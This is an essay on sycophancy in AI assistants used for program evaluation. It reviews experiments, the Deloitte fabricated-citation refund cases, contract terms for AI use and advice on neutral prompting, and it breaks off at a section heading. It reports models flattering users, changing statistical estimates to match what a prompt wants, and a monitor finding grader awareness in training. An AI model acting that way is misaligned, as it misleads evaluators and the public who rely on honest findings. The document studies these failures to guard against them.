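One way to test whether assistants lean toward the user is to change the user's stated opinion while keeping the text the same. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems, then repeated the request with a line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments became more positive when the user expressed liking and more negative when the user expressed dislike. A user's opinion could in principle be evidence of quality, but an assistant that can read the whole argument shouldn't need it.

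Other tests measure different things, so their results can conflict. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in a test of whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic in a test based on personal advice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that a model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be unreliable rather than sycophantic. They also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

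### How people judge agreeable answers

Experiments suggest that people tend to like sycophantic drafts, so evaluators and clients may not throw many of them out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

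The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that took either their side or the other side. Those who used the agreeable version became more convinced that they had been right. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants described both versions as "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

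These effects are fairly small given how unpleasant the alternative was. The disagreeable version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared support with condemnation. People might have liked a balanced answer just as much as a supportive one. An official reading a draft report is also in a different position from someone describing a family quarrel, because the official's career may depend on the program but colleagues will probably read the draft too. For evaluation, the more worrying result is that participants couldn't easily tell an agreeable adviser from an impartial one.

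A second experiment tested how agreeable answers affect someone trying to find something out. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was just that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their guess, and it gave them another example. Among those whose examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot.

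The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 becomes more confident without learning anything, because the sequence fits both the wrong rule and the right one. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would make this mistake if they assumed that the examples were a fair sample. The chatbot's examples may have been meant to illustrate the guess rather than to please anyone, but they mislead the user either way. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule. The difference from the ordinary chatbot's 5.9% could be chance, but it gives no sign that praise caused the harm.

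An evaluator could make the same mistake by telling an assistant that the course seems to have helped and asking for interview passages that illustrate this. Ten passages about grateful trainees would look like strong evidence, even if forty others had complained.

### How sycophantic current models are

The broadest recent comparison, published in October 2026, also comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages from fictional users, all written to invite agreement. The share of responses that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of any addition to the prompt, so an evaluator may gain more from choosing a good model than from wording prompts carefully. The newest models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have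 since released newer ones.

The researchers also found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Many assistants now store such information between conversations, so an assistant that has a record of who an evaluator works for may respond differently from one that doesn't.

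The user's manner also mattered. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. These were artificial messages designed to provoke sycophancy, so none of the percentages estimates how often it happens in ordinary work.

According to Ye and colleagues, the published rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both treat sycophancy as a fault, and both companies say they have reduced it. Neither set of rules clearly addresses hedging, selective framing or the omission of other views. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but an outside test on personal advice still found the model substantially sycophantic. In Anthropic's data on real conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when the user pushed back at some point and 9% otherwise. This matters for evaluators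 who use an assistant to handle a client's comments.

Some company documents from 2026 also discuss whether models take account of their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A company that finds more grader awareness has less reason to trust its own sycophancy tests, although this awareness isn't itself a measure of sycophancy.

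### How the assistant differs from an evaluator under pressure

A human evaluator has reasons both to give in to a client and to resist. The British academic who refused to drop an unflattering analysis had a professional reputation to protect and presumably didn't want to sign something misleading. An AI assistant has no contract to lose, so threats about future work don't motivate it as they would a consultant. But it has no professional reputation to protect either, and often nobody needs to threaten it, because a stray word like "clearly" in the prompt may be enough to sway it.

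Users who enjoy agreeable answers are more likely to come back, which gives the company that makes the assistant a reason to tolerate some sycophancy. Public embarrassment can lead the company to reduce it, as may have happened with GPT-4o. Embarrassment probably works best against flattery that millions of people can see, but few people would ever notice that an assistant had dropped a caveat from a report on job training.

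Another difference is that the assistant leans toward whoever is typing, who may not be the client. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, a user who disliked a text got harsher comments on it. A skeptical evaluator could therefore get a draft too hard on the program, and an evaluator who wants to resist the client could get help doing so.

An evaluator who has read an official's hopeful email can't forget it, but can ask the assistant the same question in a new conversation that leaves the email out. This works only if the assistant's memory is off, since a stored profile could reintroduce the client's hopes.

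## Agreeing independence and AI use in the contract

Evaluators can keep a client's hopes out of a prompt only if they have some control over the AI assistant, including whose account it runs in, what it remembers and who can read the conversations. It is best to settle this in the contract, before anyone knows whether the findings will be good or bad, because neither side then has much reason to want a weak rule. Professional codes already supply some of the terms, but most of those terms deal with pressure from people.

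### What the professional rules require

Under the American Evaluation Association's 2018 *Guiding Principles for Evaluators*, evaluators should represent their procedures, data and findings accurately and disclose who requested and paid for the evaluation. The principles predate AI assistants and have no rule on them. But an evaluator who signs a report saying that a training course "clearly" raised employment, when the evidence is unclear, has broken the duty of accuracy, whether the word came from the evaluator, the client or Copilot.

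The United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of the UN's evaluation offices, also sets duties for the organization that commissions an evaluation. Under UNEG's *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016), that organization's leaders must ensure that evaluators can work "without risking their career development", in the words of a Council of Europe leaflet. This helps staff evaluators who fear a bad posting, but outside consultants worry more about their next contract, which a client can withhold without giving a reason. UNDP describes independence under the norms as working "without any influence from another party", but an evaluation with a steering group cannot literally meet that standard.

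*Ethical Guidelines for Evaluation* (Duffy, Tordjman-Nebe et al., 2020) turns these norms into duties for UNEG's members. Michael Morris, who surveyed American evaluators about pressure to misrepresent findings, advised on the guidelines. Evaluators must be independent and impartial, report fairly and accurately, and answer for all their decisions. Leaders must keep evaluation separate from management, commit to publishing the results, and appoint a senior person to handle complaints about threats to independence. Duffy and colleagues also warn that powerful stakeholders may invoke "do no harm" to steer evaluators away from uncomfortable subjects.

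The guidelines have no formal enforcement mechanism. Evaluators can sign a UNEG pledge to be "independent, impartial and incorruptible", but it doesn't have the force of law. UN staff who break the pledge may be guilty of misconduct if they also violate a staff rule.

AI makes the duty to answer for every decision harder to fulfill. An assistant that summarizes 1,500 documents makes thousands of small choices about what to leave out, and the evaluator never sees most of them. The duty is useful for establishing who is to blame for a slanted summary, but it doesn't help anyone find the slant.

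UNEG (2025) approved a reference document with five ethical principles for using AI in UN evaluations. Its working group on data and AI argues there for a more comprehensive protocol, so UNEG's rules on AI are probably unfinished. In *Considerations and Practical Applications for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Evaluations*, CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centers, encourages its evaluators to "ethically explore, negotiate, and experiment" with AI tools. The parties to an evaluation contract therefore still have much to agree between themselves.

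The UK Government's 2026 *Magenta Book* gives more practical detail. Its AI guidance is new in this edition, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators remain fully accountable for what an AI model produces and should ask themselves whether they understand it and stand behind it. They should disclose any significant use of AI, name the tool and model version, and acknowledge any resulting limitations. They should also check all AI outputs for accuracy, or a representative sample if checking them all is impractical.

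The government relies on its general rules to cover independence and honest reporting. Project managers must ensure that evaluators remain independent and unbiased, and that unacknowledged assumptions about the program don't interfere with their work. Reviewers should check that the report rests on an objective, defensible reading of the results and, where possible, check every number.

The AI guidance describes bias as something a model inherits from its training data. It doesn't mention bias toward the user, which requires a different check. A reviewer might check for inherited bias by asking whether a summary overlooks older trainees or those with disabilities. To check for sycophancy, the reviewer needs to know what the client wanted and how much of that the prompt revealed, and neither is in the output. The guidance does ask evaluators to make sure that AI summaries include all the facts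 and relevant nuances, which would cover a missing confidence interval if the reviewer thought to look for one.

The government also has the evaluation's steering group oversee AI use. Because the group includes the policy team, some of the people supervising the assistant will have a stake in what it writes. An evaluator could reasonably ask for an independent expert to oversee AI use instead.

### The Deloitte case

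In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalizes jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. This was an assurance review, not a full program evaluation, but here too a department was paying for an independent opinion of its own work. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

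Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. The list appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, had confirmed that two books the report attributed to her did not exist. The report cited one or the other on six pages. An article it attributed to another scholar also seemed not to exist. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about modular system design, but Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) writes in *Fortune* that the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

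Deloitte's staff apologized immediately and told the employment department that the errors were limited to poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, the firm wrote to the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that nobody had told it about the AI use. It had approved specific AI tools only for analyzing computer code.

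Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and a spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. In a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025), the firm's Australian chief executive accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

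The case shows invented references and late disclosure, not sycophancy. Deloitte maintained that the corrections changed none of its findings, and nothing in the released letters suggests that AI made the report more favorable to the department. Sycophancy would have been much harder to catch. Crawford could tell the journalist that she hadn't written the books, but no outsider can tell that an assistant removed a caveat from a draft.

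Disclosing AI use doesn't prevent such errors either. In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte for an A$166,000 cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Deloitte had stated in the analysis that it used generative AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread. The analysis still cited sources that don't exist, which critics first pointed out on Reddit. Journalists then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. That error makes a merger look cheaper, but a single error can't show bias, and Stanciuc doesn't report that AI caused it. According to the state government, Deloitte again said that the errors did not affect its findings.

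### Which uses of AI to approve

A contract that doesn't mention AI effectively permits it. The law firm Mallesons advises Australian agencies to assume that many suppliers already use AI, possibly without the agency's knowledge. According to *Legal update no327* from AGS, the government's legal service, the Australian government published model clauses on AI on 17 March 2025. This was about three months after the Deloitte contract began. The clauses require a supplier to get written approval before using an AI system. The Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote them, offers them only as guidance and tells buyers to select clauses that fit the risks of each project.

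Approving AI by task makes more sense than approving it by product. The employment department had considered the business case for using AI in code analysis, which probably seemed the risky part. The problems came from using AI to format citations, which hardly anyone would think to ask about. Deloitte might not have regarded this use as "significant", so it could have gone undisclosed under the British rule too.

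A better threshold might be whether the AI can change the report's content. The contract could read: "The supplier will obtain approval before using AI for any task in which the AI can add, remove or alter a finding, a number, a quotation or a reference." This would exempt a spelling checker but cover an assistant asked to "tighten" a paragraph, because tightening often removes caveats.

A client with the power to approve AI use can also abuse it. If an AI analysis of interviews turns up many complaints, the client might claim to doubt the tool in order to dismiss the findings. The parties can limit this risk by agreeing on the tasks for AI before the work starts, and by allowing later refusals only for security or quality reasons that the client puts in writing.

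Approval also needs to come with checks in proportion to the task. For example, a representative sample is a poor way to check references. If 10 of a report's 200 references are invented, a random check of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of missing them all. Checking all 200 might take a day or two, a small part of the cost of most evaluations.

### Who may prompt the AI

The simplest rule is that only the evaluator's team may prompt an AI assistant for work that goes into the report. Without this rule, program staff might ask an assistant to "pull out the evidence that the course helped", and the evaluator would receive a one-sided summary without seeing the request. The rule also keeps the evaluator responsible for the report's contents, since an evaluator can hardly answer for what is missing from a document review that the client's staff produced.

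Sagmeister proposes that commissioning offices run the AI review. This seems safest where the office is separate from the program, since centrally commissioned UN reports were less positive. Program staff know the documents and can tell when an important one is missing, so they could still suggest documents or search terms without writing the prompts.

Restricting prompts to the evaluator doesn't prevent self-censorship. The contract could therefore require the team to agree on its main prompts before it knows the results, and to show those prompts to an independent reviewer.

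The parties also need to agree on who will host the AI. In the Deloitte review, the department licensed and hosted the AI tools it had approved. A department can have good reasons to do this, especially when the material is sensitive. The UK Government, for instance, forbids evaluators to put personal data into an AI system that the Civil Service hasn't explicitly approved for that purpose. But whoever hosts an assistant may be able to read the prompts or give it standing instructions that the evaluator can't see. A department's assistant may also have stored information about the program and its aims.

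A client can host the system without having this much influence over it. The contract could give the evaluator a separate workspace with memory turned off, require the client to disclose any standing instructions, and bar program staff from reading the conversations during the evaluation. Technical staff would still need some access, so the arrangement depends partly on trust.

### Whether the client may use its own assistant on drafts

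Clients will often want to run a draft report through their own AI assistant. A contract could forbid this, but the evaluator would be unlikely to detect a breach, and a ban would prevent some good uses. For example, an official can use an assistant to check whether a table contradicts the text, or ask it what a confidence interval is without embarrassment.

The main danger is one-sided questions. Suppose the smaller training study finds no clear effect, and an official asks an assistant to list the weaknesses of that finding. The assistant might reply that the sample was small, the follow-up lasted only a year and the local job market was poor. These points could all be fair, but the official would have had little reason to ask if the study had found a large effect, so only the unwelcome result gets this scrutiny.

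With AI, an official can also generate twenty plausible objections in a minute, and an evaluator may need a week to answer them properly. Some evaluators will give in on the less important ones to save time, and if all twenty favor the program, even small concessions add up. The official's AI assistant may also have a stored profile of the official, which could make it more agreeable.

A reasonable compromise is to allow the client to use AI on drafts under certain conditions. The client would disclose this use and attach the prompts. A named official who had read the relevant part of the report would take responsibility for each comment. The client would ask its assistant the same questions about favorable and unfavorable findings. It would also send comments rather than a rewritten draft, because in a rewrite the evaluator could easily miss a change from "no clear effect" to "early signs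 of an effect".

Clients may find these conditions intrusive, and some will use AI without saying so. Still, officials who expect to attach their prompts may word them more carefully. The contract should also restrict drafts to AI systems approved for confidential material, because the drafts may contain quotations that identify interviewees.

### Keeping the prompts and outputs

When the Deloitte errors emerged, the department had to rely largely on the firm's account of what its staff had used AI for. A record of prompts and outputs would have let the department check that account. Such a record is even more important for detecting sycophancy, because reviewers can see whether a prompt revealed the desired result and can later run a neutral version for comparison.

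A useful record of AI use includes the full prompt with any attached files and standing instructions, the output, the date, the model version and whether memory was on. It should also include abandoned attempts. Otherwise, an evaluator who tried five prompts and used the most flattering answer would leave a record of one apparently reasonable exchange.

Reviewers won't be able to reproduce every output. The UK Government notes that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and companies often update their models without notice. But the wording of the prompt is still evidence even if the answer changes. The government also advises departments to keep exact copies of evaluation materials, code and data that they can't make public, and departments could easily keep prompts as well.

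The strongest objection to keeping everything is that it may change how people work. Evaluators use assistants to think aloud, and some of what they type will be half-formed or unkind about the client. If they expect the client to read it, they may move these conversations to a private account, which would leave no record and put the data at greater risk. Keeping interview transcripts is also difficult because the people interviewed may not have agreed to years of storage. They should also know that AI will process their words.

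It therefore matters who holds the record. If the evaluator holds it, it is safe from the client, but the evaluator could delete an embarrassing prompt. If the department holds it, program staff may see it, and so may the public, since British freedom of information law covers research information that public authorities hold. The Deloitte letters became public through a similar law. For a large or contested evaluation, an independent office or archive could hold the record and open it only to peer reviewers and auditors. For a small evaluation, which may not justify that expense, the evaluator could keep the record for a fixed period and give a reviewer access on request.

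### Publication, payment and comments

Publishing the report regardless of its results removes one of the client's main ways of avoiding bad news. British government researchers work under a presumption that all their outputs will be published, within 12 weeks of "agreement of a final output". The UK Government also recommends that departments get ministers' offices to agree to publication plans at the start, so that nobody suspects the findings influenced decisions about publication.

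Under the 12-week rule, the 12 weeks start only when everyone agrees that the report is final, so a client can delay the start for months by repeatedly asking for revisions. AI may make this easier, because an assistant can produce another draft in minutes, which weakens the evaluator's argument that one more revision would be too much work. A contract can avoid the problem by counting the 12 weeks from the delivery of the report and letting the evaluator publish if the client doesn't.

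A client can fairly object that this might force it to publish a bad report. No department should have to release a report with invented references under its own name. Some reports contain personal or security-sensitive information. A client that can't stop damaging findings from being published may also order a weaker evaluation next time, or none at all. The parties could let an independent reviewer decide whether the report has errors serious enough to delay it. If the client only disagrees with the conclusions, it can publish a response alongside them.

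Payment terms need the same care. The Australian department could demand its last instalment back because the contract tied that payment to a final report of professional quality. This protected taxpayers from careless work, but a client who dislikes the findings can also call them poor quality and withhold the money. An evaluator with wages to pay may then decide that a disputed sentence isn't worth defending. Tying the payment to specific checks, such as whether the references exist and the analysis can be reproduced, makes it harder for a client to use payment this way.

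The contract should also specify how the client comments on drafts. It can limit the rounds of comments, usually to one or two, and require the client to send all its comments in one document, each with the commenter's name and a reason. The evaluator then replies to each comment in writing and keeps the earlier drafts. Under these terms, the British official who got an unflattering analysis cut from an executive summary would at least have had to give a reason in writing.

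Too much formality can get in the way, because officials often correct real misunderstandings in casual conversation. It is probably enough to start the formal process with the first full draft and keep earlier discussions informal. If the evaluator uses an AI assistant to revise the report, the client's comments become part of the prompt, so they belong in the record too.

An evaluator also needs someone to turn to when the client breaks these rules. Duffy and colleagues propose that UN bodies appoint a senior person to take complaints from staff and other stakeholders. A contract can name that person, or an equivalent outside the program team, so that a consultant doesn't have to complain to the official who will award the next contract.

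## Writing the instructions to the AI

Even under a good contract, the evaluator usually knows what the client hopes to read by the time the prompts are written, and can easily pass this on to the AI assistant. A directional prompt reveals which result the user wants, as in "Show how the course raised employment." A neutral prompt asks about the same result without revealing a preference, as in "Did employment differ between the two groups?" The evaluator can also convey the client's wish through the role they assign to the assistant or the documents they upload with the request.

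### One dataset, three prompts

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how a directional prompt affects an estimate. They invented five years of monthly prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others from January 2016 onward. Because they wrote the effect into the data, they knew the right answer, which evaluators of real programs never do. The mergers eventually raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and not at all in oncology, orthopedics and pediatrics, for an average of 4.17% across the six departments.

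The 4.17% is the effect at the end of the five years. Some hospitals merged up to a year later than others, and prices took up to two years to finish rising. A correct analysis that averages over all the months after the merger therefore gives a smaller number, 1.8% or 2.2% depending on the method. A model's estimate of 2% was decent, but a better one required accounting for both the delay and the differences between departments.

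The researchers gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could run code. The neutral prompt began, "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." The positive one began, "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger," and the negative one, "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger." Each model answered each prompt 30 times, except Google's four models, which cost far more to run and answered 15 times. The researchers then repeated everything with the hospitals relabeled as stores and the prices as revenue, which brought the total to 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2 extracted the estimates without being given the model or prompt that had produced them, and a research assistant who checked 46 responses got almost the same numbers.

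To measure how far a model gave in to the negative prompt, Allen and Peterson used a ratio they call compliance:

compliance = (neutral mean − pressured mean) / neutral mean

If a model's average estimate is 4.0% under the neutral prompt and 1.0% under the negative one, its compliance is (4.0 − 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.75, meaning the estimated effect shrank by three-quarters. Compliance is 0 if the estimate doesn't change and 1 if it falls to zero. The researchers calculated compliance separately for each department and averaged the six results.

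The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted their estimates the most. The negative prompt sharply reduced the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the best models at the time. The positive prompt tended to raise the leading models' estimates, but less consistently. The results were much the same in the version with stores.

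The prompts also affected the choice of method. Models were generally most likely to control for lasting differences between hospitals when the prompt was neutral. Very few accounted for the effect's slow buildup, which makes the effect look larger, and those that did were mostly leading models given the positive prompt. A directional prompt can therefore lead a model to choose the right method for a bad reason, and a reviewer who looks only at the method would approve it.

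One possible explanation is that a better model can find a wider range of defensible analyses, and so has more ways to produce the result the user wants. It may also be better at inferring what that result is.

### How far to trust the experiment

The compliance ratio works badly when the true effect is zero, as it was in three of the six departments. Suppose a model estimates the effect in oncology at 0.1% under the neutral prompt and −0.1% under the negative one. Its compliance is (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 2, twice the score of a model that abandoned a real effect entirely, although a change of 0.2 percentage points could easily be noise. If the two estimates are −0.1% and −0.3%, the drop is the same, but compliance is −2, which counts as strong resistance. A few scores like these could change the models' ranking.

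The difference between the two estimates would have been a safer measure than their ratio, but the main finding doesn't depend on the ratio alone. The average estimates also fell under negative pressure, as did a separate nine-point score for methods and accuracy, which dropped most for the models that had scored best. The evidence that accuracy and stability trade off is weaker, because it comes from 14 models from four companies, and models from the same company probably resemble each other.

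A high score on an accuracy test doesn't show how a model behaves when the prompt reveals what the user wants. The trade-off doesn't mean that an evaluator should choose a weaker model, though. A model that reported an effect of 12% under every prompt would be perfectly stable but useless.

A more basic objection is that "I want to show" may read as a request for advocacy. A research assistant who heard "use the attached dataset to show this effect" might assume the job was to build the best case, and a model that does the same is arguably following instructions. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful analyst could present the findings charitably, add caveats or suggest other analyses while keeping the conclusions fixed. In their view, a stated preference shouldn't change the size of an estimate or whether it is statistically significant.

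I think the reply is right about what an evaluator needs, since a report's readers will take the number as a finding whatever led the model to produce it. But the objection still affects how to interpret the experiment, which shows what happens when a user more or less orders a result. Few evaluators would type that they want to show the course worked, though many more would mention in passing that the department is hoping for good news. The experiment doesn't show how much such a remark would change the estimate.

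An evaluation under pressure to find success where there was none is closer to the negative prompt, because in both cases the user wants a conclusion that the data contradict. The positive prompt sounds more like what clients usually want, which is to hear that their program had an effect, but it pushed toward a true conclusion, since the mergers really had raised prices.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, offers some evidence on them from 106 models released up to October 2026, using questions about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. In five of six model families, the newer versions had become less likely to agree when the user added "right?" than when asked a neutral question. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 percentage points less often. But when the user first said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked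 whether it was the better name, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

This result is weak evidence about estimates, because agreeing with someone about a cat's name is harmless and the models had no data to get wrong. But it suggests that newer models may have learned to resist one suspicious phrase while still being influenced by what the user wants. A model that answers skeptically when an evaluator asks "The course worked, right?" may still be swayed by subtler hints.

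The hospital experiment also had no human analysts, so it can't show whether an evaluator under pressure would have skewed the estimate just as much without AI. It does show that a few words in the instructions, which the evaluator writes, are enough to change the estimate.

### Giving the assistant a role

Guides to prompting often recommend starting with a role, such as "You are an experienced statistician." The Australian Centre for Evaluation, part of the Australian Treasury, gives the same advice in *Using Artificial Intelligence tools to support evaluation in the Australian Government*, a series of videos and tip sheets for public servants. The tip sheet on drafting recommendations, last updated on 2 October 2025, is one of the few pieces of official advice on how to word prompts for an evaluation.

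The Australian Centre for Evaluation's *Prompting tips* (2025) gives officials much sensible advice, such as avoiding leading prompts, asking for page references, and having the assistant answer "I don't know" when it lacks the data. But the third in its sequence of five sample prompts begins "You are a policy advisor to the Secretary of the Department" and tells the assistant to answer all later prompts in this role. The Secretary is the department's most senior official and may have approved the program.

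The order of the prompts limits the damage, because the assistant summarizes the findings before it is given a role. The recommendations come afterward, and it is reasonable to fit them to the person who has to act on them. However, the role applies for the rest of the conversation, so if an official later asks the assistant to shorten the findings, it will do so as a policy adviser.

The fourth prompt has a different problem. It asks for recommendations "for program improvement," which assumes that the program will continue. If the evaluation found that the course had no effect and cost a great deal, closing it should be among the options, but an assistant that follows the prompt literally won't suggest it.

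The Australian Centre for Evaluation's *Prompting tips* (2025) on reporting give the assistant a similar role, policy adviser to a minister, for drafting a one-page brief from an evaluation report. This seems riskier, because a brief restates the findings and may be the only page the minister reads. The Centre's *Prompting tips* (2025) on evidence synthesis are good neutral prompts for an evaluator to copy, because they assign no role and tell the assistant to look for conflicting findings and gaps in the evidence.

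Nobody seems to have tested how the policy adviser role affects an evaluation. It might have little effect, or even help, since a good adviser tells the Secretary about problems before journalists report them. The closest evidence is from finance and law.

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,575 financial reports that large American companies had filed with the stock market regulator. The models scored each report from −1 (bad news) to +1 (good news) and were told to base this score only on the evidence. A separate score could reflect the investor's preferences. The researchers gave the models roles such as risk manager or short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls). The four roles with the strongest effects moved the evidence-only score by 0.20 on average. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.02 to 0.40.

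A role could change the score by changing which passages the model's search tool picked out or how the model read them. To separate the two, Asaad and colleagues gave every role identical passages. 69% of the effect remained, so most of it came from how the model read the passages. Checking that an assistant has cited real passages wouldn't reveal this, because the model gave different scores based on the same passages.

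The researchers also tried describing the user instead of assigning the role. They kept the assistant as a neutral analyst, rather than a short seller, and told it that it was serving an investor worried about losses. This reduced the effect of the role by 73% in the median model. Some of the reduction may be because a worried investor, unlike a short seller, doesn't want the price to fall. Still, a public servant could easily replace "You are a policy advisor to the Secretary" with "The reader is the Secretary of the department, who is not a statistician." This tells the assistant about the reader without asking it to think like someone with a stake in the program.

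These results may not carry over to the assistants evaluators use, because all 12 models had weights anyone can download and none was a leading commercial model. The scores also had no known right answer, so a shift isn't necessarily an error. But the effect that remained was two to four times as large for smaller companies as for the largest ones, possibly because the models knew less about the smaller ones. They probably know even less about a regional job-training course.

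*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) had two models summarize 200 Swiss court decisions in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one side, or with no role. Summaries written as an attorney left out more of the facts than those written as a judge or with no role. An AI grader scored the summaries for bias from 0 to 10, and the defense attorney's averaged about 7.0, compared with 6.5 for the judge's and 6.6 for the prosecutor's.

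Half a point is a modest difference, and the roles came with different instructions. The judge's instructions were to be impartial and the prosecutor's were to consider evidence on both sides, but the defense attorney's were to summarize arguments that supported the client. The experiment therefore can't show whether the role's title or its instructions caused the difference. This suggests that evaluators would be safer assigning the AI a role with an explicit duty of impartiality. The prompt for the policy adviser in the Australian tips includes no such duty, so it leaves open what kind of adviser the model should be.

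*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also reports that assigned analyst roles changed the conclusions AI models drew from the same data. Models may reason with less bias when they have no role. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models with no assigned personality did not reproduce the biased reasoning that people had shown in four studies of political opinion. The simplest course is to assign no role when asking a model what the evidence shows.

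### Documents that carry the client's hopes

Even when an evaluator writes a neutral prompt, the attached documents can bias the AI in the program's favor, as with the program's brochure, the minister's launch speech or a file called "success stories." The terms of reference may have the same effect less obviously, for example if they say that the evaluation will "demonstrate the program's impact."

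Such documents could influence the output in two ways. The assistant may treat publicity as evidence, so that a brochure's claim that the course "transforms lives" appears in the summary as a finding. The documents also show what the client wants to hear, even if the evaluator avoids mentioning it. No experiment seems to have measured either effect in an evaluation. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) describes a test motivated by the same concern, in which a financial assistant comes across the user's preferences while looking something up in its memory or another tool, rather than in the prompt.

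The wording of the prompt can make this worse. When there are many documents, an assistant often reads only the passages a search selects. In the finance experiment, the assistant read eight passages from each filing. If an evaluator asks for evidence that the course helped people, the search will probably favor the brochure and success stories over a monitoring report that lists how many trainees dropped out.

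Some of the client's documents contain facts that the evaluator needs. A launch speech, for example, may be the best record of what the program promised. Separating the tasks is therefore better than leaving out all the documents. The assistant can extract the program's stated aims from the publicity in one conversation, then analyze the results in a new conversation without the publicity. Where a document has to stay in, the evaluator can tell the assistant who wrote it and why: "This brochure is the department's own advertising. Use it only for the dates and content of the course."

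### What makes a prompt neutral

The Australian tips recommend that officials share plenty of context and avoid leading prompts, which can be hard to do together. A useful test is whether a detail should change how a competent analyst handles the data. For example, the analyst needs to know that one training center closed for two months, or that the employment figures come from tax records and miss informal work, but not that the spending review is in March or that the minister is fond of the program.

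The phrasing of a prompt also affects how sycophantic the answer is. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, tested three models on 440 prompts about subjects such as hobbies and health. Some prompts asked a question, and others turned it into a statement, a belief or a firm conviction. The answers to questions were hardly sycophantic. The answers to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' sycophancy scale, and the more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was.

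Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Having the models turn a user's statement into a question before answering also reduced sycophancy more than simply telling them not to be sycophantic. Evaluators can do this rewording themselves, as long as the question doesn't assume its answer.

Many users add a line such as "be objective" or "don't just tell me what I want to hear." Evidence that this works is mixed. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that telling models not to be sycophantic moderately reduced sycophancy and sometimes backfired. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), the instruction made GPT-4.1 biased against the user and had little effect on a smaller model.

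Asking for harsh criticism can be worse, because it pushes the model toward a negative conclusion. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that a model told to be brutally critical misreported a real effect as doubtful in 97% of its responses. The Australian tips suggest asking the assistant to be "appropriately critical," which is much milder and probably harmless, but doesn't tell the assistant what to look for.

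A more promising instruction is to have the model consider what it would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić found that this nearly eliminated sycophancy in the six models they tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. For the training course, an evaluator could write, "Before you answer, consider whether you would read these results the same way if I had told you the course was expected to fail." This instruction makes most sense as a backup when the evaluator can't remove every hint, because it also draws the assistant's attention to expectations.

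### A poor prompt, rewritten

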